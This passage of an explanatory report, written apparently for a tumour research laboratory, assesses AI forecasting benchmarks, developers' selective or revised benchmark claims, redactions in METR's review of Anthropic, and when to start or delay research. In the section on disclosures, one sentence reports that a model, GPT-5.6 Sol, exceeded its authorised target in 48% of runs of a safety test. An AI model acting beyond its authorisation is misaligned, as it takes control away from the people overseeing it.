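| The price ten days later, when forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The post describes this as the price that entrants saw, but its test uses a later price, which reflects ten more days of news. Compared with the price entrants actually saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying that price. About a quarter did better, though some of them were probably lucky.

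The baseline models' results are a reason for the tumour laboratory to be cautious about AI forecasts. When given the market price, these models did worse than if they had copied it, and without the price they did little better than if they had answered 50% to every question. No market quotes a price for whether the hospital will allow a model to be used on patient data, so an AI system would have to forecast that without one. The leading systems have tools that the baseline models lack, so they would probably do better than 51.5 without a price, but their scores on market questions don't show how much better.

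### Metaculus's professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the two-year gap by having professional forecasters and bots compete on the same questions each season. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

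The professionals led the bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. The spring season was small, and the Metaculus analysis gives a 95% interval from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equal. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer.

Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points because the average included many weak forecasters. A laboratory that combines several AI forecasts should choose systems with good track records instead of collecting as many as possible.

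This evidence comes mainly from short forecasts. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, but that contest covers only about four months. On ForecastBench, most of the questions resolved so far are those with the shortest deadlines, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The laboratory's questions about 2028 are well beyond this range.

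### CUSP and scientific advances

Skill at forecasting elections and interest rates may not carry over to science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tests this with CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. The questions ask whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it, when it will become public, and how the model itself would solve the problem.

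One question was whether researchers would demonstrate, by December 2025, compounds that strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely. When asked for a date, it gave November 2029. The result came out in December 2025.

These are the results for events after each model's training data ended:

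| Model | Training data ends | Right approach (chance: 25%) | Yes or no (chance: 50%) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79% | 49% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 70% | 53% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 59% | 48% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53% | 52% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 47% | 53% | 12 months late |
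| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 43% | 45% | 4 months late |

The models were good at recognising a likely approach, but on the yes-or-no questions they were overconfident and all scored below the 57% they would have got by always answering "no". When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach without seeing any options, its answers averaged only 5 out of 10.

GPT-5.4's low score on the yes-or-no questions may have as much to do with the claims it was given as with its forecasting ability. The claims were very narrow, and some had been altered slightly to make them false. The model also scored about 50% on events from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about.

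The way CUSP selects events partly explains the late dates too, because it asks for dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose advances arrive evenly over the four years after a model's training data ends, so that the best single guess for each is two years. If a test includes only the advances from the first seven months, that guess will be about 20 months late on average, even though nothing is wrong with it. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the events would beat every model, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

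In a small comparison covering 100 events, all in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly with the same evidence. GPT-4o was the only model compared with people, and it was the weakest model at predicting dates. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may still have remembered part of the answer.

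The models CUSP tested are now old. By December 2026, the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*. CUSP's main test also ran its models without the search and repeated forecasts that a system like Cassi's uses. Neither CUSP's results nor those of the general tournaments show whether today's best systems would succeed.

Two related studies examine narrower predictions. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Such predictions could help the laboratory choose between experiments, but they wouldn't show when an AI model will be able to design them. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), models predict an existing model's score on a new benchmark from a written description of the task. The laboratory could use these predictions to decide which tests to build, but it would still need a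 separate forecast of how much later models will improve.

### Forecasting AI with an outdated model

A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so the data may not show how good current AI is. Suppose the best TumourBench score in the training data is 30%, from late 2025, but the best score in late 2026 is 50%. With the same growth in log-odds, the forecast for June 2028 is 60% from the old score and 78% from the current one. The model can avoid this error if it searches for the latest score, finds the right page and uses it.

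The models tested in CUSP predicted the timing of AI advances more accurately than that of advances in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine, but their forecasts for AI could still be too late. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

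Forecasters who are more accurate in general have also underestimated AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI announced its disputed proof of one in September. Some experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see the recent misses as one large, correlated error, which may not recur. Others suspect that base rates are a poor guide to AI progress.

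Telling the system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. The institute's experts said a model given this instruction just raises all its AI-related estimates, without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Leaks in backtests

Developers can test an AI forecaster on thousands of old questions, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is from later. The paper proposes breaking the model's reasoning into single claims, dating each one, and keeping only those that someone could have known at the time.

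Search engines also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search about 6 January 2021 that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article doesn't mention the attack on the US Capitol, but it was relevant to the query only because of that day's events.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a company closes in 2024, journalists write little about it in 2025, so questions generated from 2025 news will rarely cover it. A model could then score well by assuming that every company in the test survives. When a vendor advertises its accuracy, the laboratory should therefore ask what share of the forecasts were made before anyone knew the outcomes.

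### Conditional questions

Research groups often want to know what will follow from a decision, such as whether they will finish a project on time if they adopt a particular model. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one than on ordinary questions. Newer systems may be better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* (November 2026), the company Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, though this is the company's own assessment.

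Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a group that wants to know the effect of its decision. Suppose half of all laboratories have a strong data team. Of these, 80% adopt the model and 60% finish on time. Of the others, 20% adopt it and 30% finish on time. In both cases, adopting the model has no effect on the chance of finishing on time. Yet 54% of the adopters finish on time, compared with 36% of the rest, because most of the adopters have strong data teams.

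The laboratory can reduce this problem by including details such as its staff, data and past delays in the question, and asking for one forecast with the model and one without it. An AI system can do this for hundreds of combinations, which would exhaust a human panel. But the laboratory can check only the forecast for the choice it makes. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore studying such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe both results.

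### What a research group can use now

AI forecasters are most trustworthy on questions like those in the tournaments. The laboratory could ask them whether a regulator will adopt a privacy rule by spring, or whether a developer will release a model within three months. Metaculus's Autocast already forecasts almost any question a user enters, according to Hanania in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

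For its 2028 questions, the laboratory will get more from the system's research than from its final probability. The system can find comparable cases, list obstacles and identify a rule that nobody in the group knew about. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, treats his company's system as another professional whose work helps him improve his own forecast. The laboratory should give the system the latest scores with their dates, and ask for the probability that the event won't happen as well as the probability that it will. If the two don't add up to about 100%, the laboratory shouldn't give much weight to either.

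CUSP gives little reason to rely on such a system to decide which research to fund or to predict when a breakthrough will come. For benchmark scores, extrapolating the trend remains the better starting point until an AI system has outperformed it on questions about AI progress. AI forecasts cost a few dollars each, so the laboratory can record them beside its own from the start, but this will not shorten the wait to find out which were right.

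## Commercial incentives and published claims

Trend lines, expert panels and AI forecasters all start from published results, many of which developers publish about their own products. Large sums depend on what people believe about those products. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after the company disclosed some financial details.

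A developer can give a false impression of its model even when the test scores it publishes are accurate. The developer chooses which benchmark to feature, which harness and budget to use, which rival to compare with, which results to leave out and when to announce. Each of these choices can favour the product even if it is defensible.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with reasoning switched off, so the features mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

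OpenAI had argued for its own settings five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game from the start each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. ChatGPT and Codex use the same settings, so OpenAI considers results obtained with them a better guide to what customers get.

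ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare different developers' models under the same conditions. Both positions are reasonable, because a laboratory that will use Codex should care about the score with OpenAI's settings, while a forecaster who extrapolates from older models needs a score from the harness used to test those models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news sites, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. On the log-odds scale, the gain from 7.8% to 62.7% is 3.0, and the gain from 7.8% to 99.9% is 9.4. A forecaster who relied on the headlines would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about three.

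The 99.9% score doesn't show that Astra was better than its rivals either. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5, an older model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

The level of reasoning effort is another choice that affects published scores. ARC Prize tested six levels, and with OpenAI's settings "high" scored best instead of "max", though "high" ranked third under the standard harness. OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are the maximum at any effort level, but a customer with a new problem doesn't know in advance which level will do best.

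### Edits on launch day

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of Astra's launch page and found that five measures had changed within hours. One was the FrontierMath Tier 4 score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and later to 83%. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. On the benchmark's 41 private problems, these percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solutions for Fable 5.1 and 40 for Astra, so Astra's lead went from four problems to eight and then to six.

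Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented facts, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is larger than sampling error.

Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available model. Some edits raised the scores of two models from its rival Anthropic on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version and test settings are still changing.

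At least one edit has an innocent explanation. An early draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the final page gave 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the effort level with the best score, as its disclaimer allows.

A launch page also emphasises some tests over others. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as the model it replaced and five points below Fable 5.1. Astra had improved on long office tasks but got worse at scientific Python, the kind of programming the tumour laboratory needs. Independent indices also depend on which tasks they include. By 7 September, Artificial Analysis had moved to a newer version with harder tasks, and Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place.

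Some distortions are just mistakes. For example, PC Gamer noticed that a chart OpenAI showed at the GPT-5 launch in 2025 had bars of equal height for 69.1% and 30.8%.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, let some companies do this. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. No academic laboratory tested any private variants during the three months of the study.

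The highest of many noisy scores is too high even if all the models are identical. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. A true 20-point lead would win a model only 53% of votes, but near the top of the leaderboard, 20 points could raise it several places.

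When the variants differ in quality, picking the highest-rated one also selects for real quality, which is harmless if the company releases that variant. In a second trial, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model and got ratings of 1059 and 1097. Their estimates of the total advantage are less certain. They report in one part of the paper that testing ten variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50.

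Companies that privately test more variants also see more of the questions that Arena's users ask, and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. Arena's organisers disputed several of the findings. The duplicate submission is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the simulation.

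Selection affects forecasts mainly when it changes over time. If every developer always published the best of 27 variants, all ratings would be too high by a similar amount and the trend would have the right slope. But if developers went from testing one variant to testing 27 within a year, the trend would include 20 points of progress that never happened. Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings to forecast other benchmarks, so such an error would have carried over into their results.

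Rapid changes at the top of a leaderboard may have the same cause. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could build two leading models in a week, and think it was more likely testing several at once and could choose when to reveal them.

### FrontierMath's funding and the o3 score

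OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored below 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding before the announcement, and that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark learned of it only afterwards. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had access to most of the problems but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

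No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement, and the later results on Tier 4's withheld problems don't suggest that access helped. But readers in December 2024 couldn't weigh the risk because they didn't know about it.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after announcing it, and Epoch measured a score of about 10%. Epoch gave several reasons why OpenAI might have scored higher, including a stronger harness, more computing power and a different set of problems. ARC Prize said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the final version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computing power.

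Epoch's best run of o3 reached only about 18.7%. Each figure could be accurate for the model and settings that produced it. The announcement was a reasonable forecast of what would be possible within a year, but it didn't accurately describe what a research group could buy in April.

Meta's Llama 4 caused a similar dispute that month because the version with a high Arena rating was not the one developers could download. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, said after leaving that the company had "fudged" the results.

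### Claims of discovery

A claim of scientific discovery can fail in more ways than a benchmark score can. The result may be wrong, it may already be known, or people rather than the model may have done the decisive part of the work. If a reader gives the claim an 80% chance of avoiding each of these problems, and the problems are independent, the chance that it avoids all three is about 51%.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were correct, but other people had already published them. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted it, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature.

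Finding ten forgotten papers is still useful, and a laboratory that needs literature searches could have learned something from the episode. But it was a poor basis for pessimism about AI in mathematics. Within a year, in 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved several open Erdős problems in Bloom's own benchmark.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because "helped discover" is compatible with a lot of human work, but they support different forecasts. If Claude found the system from raw data, a laboratory might expect it to find others. If Claude built on the group's four years of unpublished research, the laboratory should expect help mainly in areas its staff already know well.

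OpenAI also announced a proof in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its status and who deserves credit for it are disputed. The Clay Institute's two-year rule prevents official recognition before autumn 2028, but specialists may reach agreement much earlier. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of other manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs, and warned that the rest could contain errors.

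Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show where its ideas came from, so everyone can accept the proof and still dispute who deserves credit. This dispute is the more relevant one for the tumour laboratory, because a model that finds a proof alone offers a different kind of help from one that completes a specialist's nearly finished argument.

### Reasons to disclose less

Developers have incentives to make bold claims about their models, but they also have reasons to hide or understate what the models can do, as METR found in its investigation of Anthropic's progress.

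METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything in its roughly 100-page report. In return, METR could describe its access, state that there were redactions and say which findings depended on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz lists the data METR received, including training compute, unreleased models' scores and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items from METR.

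Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded for the company, said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, though he wrote that he thought Anthropic had "made the right call."

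The report came out on 5 November, ten days after Anthropic filed for its share offering (Anthropic, 2026). The timing doesn't show that the offering influenced the redactions, and McCandlish says the project began earlier in the year. Still, a company about to sell shares has mixed incentives about what to publish. Evidence of rapid progress may attract investors, but details could help rivals, and evidence of danger could attract regulators. US securities law also restricts what a company may say publicly around an offering.

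METR was allowed to show the benchmark scores behind its estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down, according to Mowshowitz. A forecast for June 2028 depends heavily on whether the fast pace will last, so the redacted analysis is the part the laboratory most needs. The laboratory can treat METR's view as a well-informed judgement, but it shouldn't narrow its forecast interval as if it had seen the evidence itself.

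Redactions don't always matter this much. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that OpenAI's review of METR's earlier GPT-5 evaluation led to some cuts, but that none of them changed the conclusions.

METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress was accelerating at the time. An outsider who assumed that companies always exaggerate would have discounted a claim that was already too low.

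Safety policies give developers another reason to be cautious about declaring capabilities. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities requires stronger safeguards, so declaring such a capability costs money and can delay a release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic's 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 at the third level of safeguards broke a 2023 promise to define the fourth level before any model reached the third. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed warning tests from the original promise were missing.

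Forecasters therefore shouldn't use a company's declaration as a direct measure of ability. The company may rewrite the threshold before the question resolves, or apply the safeguards as a precaution before it knows whether the model has the capability. Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' report in November and thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

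Anthropic's share prospectus reflects both kinds of incentive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as playing down the danger of AI while presenting the use of AI to build better AI as the core of the business. Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* notes that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its public positions on safety could bring political backlash.

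### Disclosures against a company's interest

A statement that harms the company making it deserves extra weight. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and could have kept advertising high scores on it, but it published the audit that exposed the benchmark's faults. It also publishes how often its agents fail at its researchers' tasks, and Naam used those figures as evidence for his criticism. Anthropic's August risk report may have understated acceleration, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company didn't have to disclose.

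A company's admission of a flaw in one model can also help advertise another. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new safety test. In the same sentence, it reported 0% for Astra, the model it was launching.

Audits can introduce bias even if every correction is right. OpenAI began examining ARC-AGI-3 because its model's score looked too low. Suppose half of a developer's scores are 4 points too low because of faulty tests and half are 4 points too high, so the average error is zero. If the developer investigates and corrects only the scores that are too low, the average error becomes 2 points in its favour. A correction that lowers the company's own score, or that an outside group makes, is therefore better evidence of a fair process.

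### How leaders' predictions turned out

Company leaders know about unreleased models and plans, but they also need investors, customers and staff. Their dated predictions have a mixed record:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Anthropic reported 90% for its own code in September 2026, after 18 months |
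| Sam Altman, June 2025: systems that find novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | Right, if disproving an open conjecture in May 2026 counts |
| Altman, October 2025: OpenAI will have an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI declared this goal met in September 2026 |

Amodei's prediction got the direction of change right but was at least a year early. In October 2025, he said it had already come true within Anthropic. The company later said Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, so 90% can't have been true of the whole company in October unless the share then fell, though it may have been true of some teams. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the September figure, which comes from a document that exposes the company to legal claims if it misleads investors. The 18 months also fit Todd's rule of reading "in six months"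 as "in six to 18 months".

OpenAI set the goal for its research intern, chose the definition and measured the result, which gave it more control over the outcome than anyone has over the world's code. Under its definition, people still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A company's target can be a good guide to what it will build, but the laboratory should ask which tasks the company will accept as proof that it has met the target.

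Many published claims can't be scored for accuracy. Anthropic, for example, tells prospective shareholders that AI, if managed well, could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". The claim has no date or probability, so it can't help a tumour research group decide what to do in 2028.

### Evaluators, investors and critics

Independent evaluators depend on developers for access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free tokens and access to models. Amodei has also named METR as a suitable organisation to place evaluators inside AI companies, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR has still criticised them, for example in its finding about Anthropic's August risk report. Its focus on AI risk could also bias it in the opposite direction, towards findings that make progress look fast and dangerous.

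Some evaluators sell services to the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines evaluators that keep part of their testing secret, such as Scale AI, which has also sold training data to AI developers. Secret questions prevent contamination, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's choice of questions and graders.

AI companies' suppliers are often also their investors. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have large computing contracts with Anthropic, and Mint notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers already own shares in the company or will after the offering. These businesses gain if people expect AI to improve quickly. Start-ups that build research tools on other companies' models also gain, because their customers are paying partly for future improvements.

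Critics have interests too. LeCun, who argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, now runs a company that is developing a different approach. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on scepticism about AI companies. An interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. For example, Cohere competes with Meta, but that doesn't change the fact that Meta tested 27 variants.

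### A procedure for reading a claim

A research group can check most claims in under an hour:

1. Write down the task, model version, harness, budget, number of attempts and success rate. Mark anything the developer doesn't state as unknown.
2. Check whether the developer tested the model that customers can use. If not, treat the result as a forecast of a future product.
3. Find the previous model's score under the same conditions, and use only that pair to update a trend.
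4. Find out who paid for the test, who ran it and who could see the answers.
5. Look for an independent result on the test closest to the group's own work, especially if the developer didn't feature it.
6. For a discovery, ask separately whether it is correct, whether it is new and what people contributed.
7. Wait a few weeks if no decision depends on the claim, then check whether the figures have changed.

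Applying the third step to Astra's 99.9% replaces the headline comparison with 7.8% and 62.7%, and applying the fifth reveals the decline in scientific Python. The tumour laboratory would then have good reason to raise its forecast for ARC-AGI-3, but little reason to raise the one for the 20 datasets.

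## Planning research when models change quickly

Even a group that interprets every launch claim correctly may not know whether to start a long project now. If next year's models will do the work in half the time, the group might finish sooner by waiting for them.

### Start now or wait

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) worked out when astronomers should put off a long calculation. Computers of a given price were doubling in speed every 18 months, so for a long enough calculation, someone who waited and then bought a faster machine would finish before someone who started at once. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

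Suppose a project takes $W$ months with today's tools, the tools double in speed every $T$ months, and the group can't change them once it has started. If the group waits $s$ months, it finishes after

$$F(s) = s + W \cdot 2^{-s/T}$$

A longer wait makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$1 - \frac{W \ln 2}{T}\, 2^{-s/T} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^* = \frac{T}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{W \ln 2}{T}$$

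The best wait $s^*$ is positive only if $W$, the time the work would take if started now, exceeds $T/\ln 2$, where $T$ is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 18 months, this threshold is 26 months. If AI doubled the speed of research every 12 months, the threshold would be 17.3 months. A group with 36 months of work would then finish soonest by waiting 12.7 months. The work would take another 17.3 months, so the group would finish at month 30 instead of month 36.

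That gain disappears when the assumptions change. If the group can replace its tools during the work, its speed in month $u$ is $2^{u/T}$, and adding up the work done by month $t$ gives a finishing time of

$$t = T \log_2\left(1 + \frac{W \ln 2}{T}\right)$$

For the same 36 months of work and a doubling time of 12 months, the results are:

| What speeds up | Tools | Best wait | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
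| All of the work | Fixed at the start | 12.7 months | Month 30 |
| Half of the work | Fixed at the start | 0.7 months | Month 36 |
| All of the work | Replaceable | None | Month 19.5 |
| Half, done first | Replaceable | None | Month 30.3 |
| Half, done last | Replaceable | None | Month 23.4 |

When only half of the work speeds up and the tools are fixed, waiting saves less than half a day at best. The order of the work matters more than the starting date if the tools can be replaced. The tumour laboratory should collect samples first and postpone as much analysis as it can, but it needs to analyse an early batch to check that the samples are good.

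The calculation also needs a doubling time for the speed of research, which nobody knows. METR's doubling time is not a substitute, because a model that completes tasks twice as long doesn't make a project twice as fast. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the astronomers' calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If a group waits 12.7 months and its tools don't improve at all, it finishes at month 48.7, almost 13 months later than if it had started immediately. If the tools improve as assumed, it finishes six months sooner than if it had started immediately. If those are the only two possibilities, the group should wait only if it is more than 68% sure that the tools will improve as assumed.

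A post from early 2025, *you should delay engineering heavy research*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety. It suggests assuming that coding time halves every year and, before starting a large project, writing down why it has to happen this year and not in two years, when it would need a quarter of the engineering. Its author reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and judged about half to be mistimed. One described a competition in attacking and defending models that were soon outdated. These are one person's judgements about their own work, but the review takes little time and other researchers could copy it.

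The post also lists work that shouldn't wait, such as reporting a security flaw, removing an obstacle for other researchers, or building skills that will last. Another reason to start is that a rival group may publish first. A different group independently did much of the work in one of the five papers and published it a week later.

### Pilots and full commitments

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds a small trial to the choice between starting and waiting. In its two-period model, an organisation can build a full system now, wait and decide later, or pay for a pilot that teaches its staff something and then decide.

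Suppose a full AI analysis system would cost the tumour laboratory $60,000 to build and save $40,000 worth of work in its first year. Next year's models are equally likely to be no better or three times as useful. A pilot would cost $5,000 and save no work, but the staff would learn enough from it to make a later system 20% more useful. They would learn as much by building the full system.

| Choice | Expected value over two years |
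|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to change the model | $28,000 |
| Wait | $30,000 |
| Pilot now, then decide | $37,000 |
| Build now, and capture half of the later improvement | $52,000 |
| Build now, and capture all of it | $76,000 |

The pilot is better than waiting because it costs $5,000 and builds skills worth $12,000 on average. Building now is the best choice if the system can capture more than 19% of the improvement in models.

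Tewari also proves that more uncertainty about future models raises the value of waiting and of piloting, but not of building now. Faster expected progress can make building now relatively less attractive if the system would be hard to upgrade. The analysis comes from a venture capital firm and uses no data from real organisations, so these are results about a theoretical model. For a laboratory, the useful question is how much of a better AI model's advantage its existing pipeline could use.

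### A private test set

A private test set consists of tasks from a group's own work, which the group keeps unpublished and reruns on each new model. The tumour laboratory's 20 datasets are an example. Building and using one takes six steps:

1. Choose finished jobs whose correct result the group knows. Include awkward ones, such as the files in which two clinics coded the same treatment differently.
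2. Write down everything the result must contain, including what the staff take for granted.
3. Let a program score as much as possible, for example by planting known faults in the files, and have the statistician read the rest.
4. Run the old and new models in the same weeks, with the same harness and budget, about five times per task.
5. Compare them task by task. Count refusals and unreadable files separately from wrong answers.
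6. Keep the tasks and scores on the group's own computers.

The last step protects against losing access to the tests as well as leaking them. OpenAI made its evaluation tool read-only and scheduled its shutdown for 30 November 2026, so anyone who had stored tests only there had to move them.

Comparing models by task matters because a higher average can hide losses on some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3% of the items the success rate fell by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain. They found the same pattern of gains and losses in every comparison.

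Some losses are easy to repair. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction score by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 when the scoring program ignored surface formatting. A laboratory with a similar problem could fix it with a few lines of code and keep the new model.

Fifty runs per task would be too expensive for most groups, and a single run is too few. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of the others as changed. Five runs are a compromise that will reveal only large changes on any one dataset.

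Model updates are especially likely to break requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models got worse after an update in 22.9% of the cases it examined, and that large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements. For example, switching from one version of GPT-4o to another made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

Experts also need to examine the errors. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and Bhattarai, 2026) describes a test of 250 questions on nuclear fusion. Frontier models scored highest overall, ahead of a model trained specially for the subject, but still made critical physics errors, mostly in numerical calculations. Radha and colleagues advise groups to test existing models before paying to specialise one.

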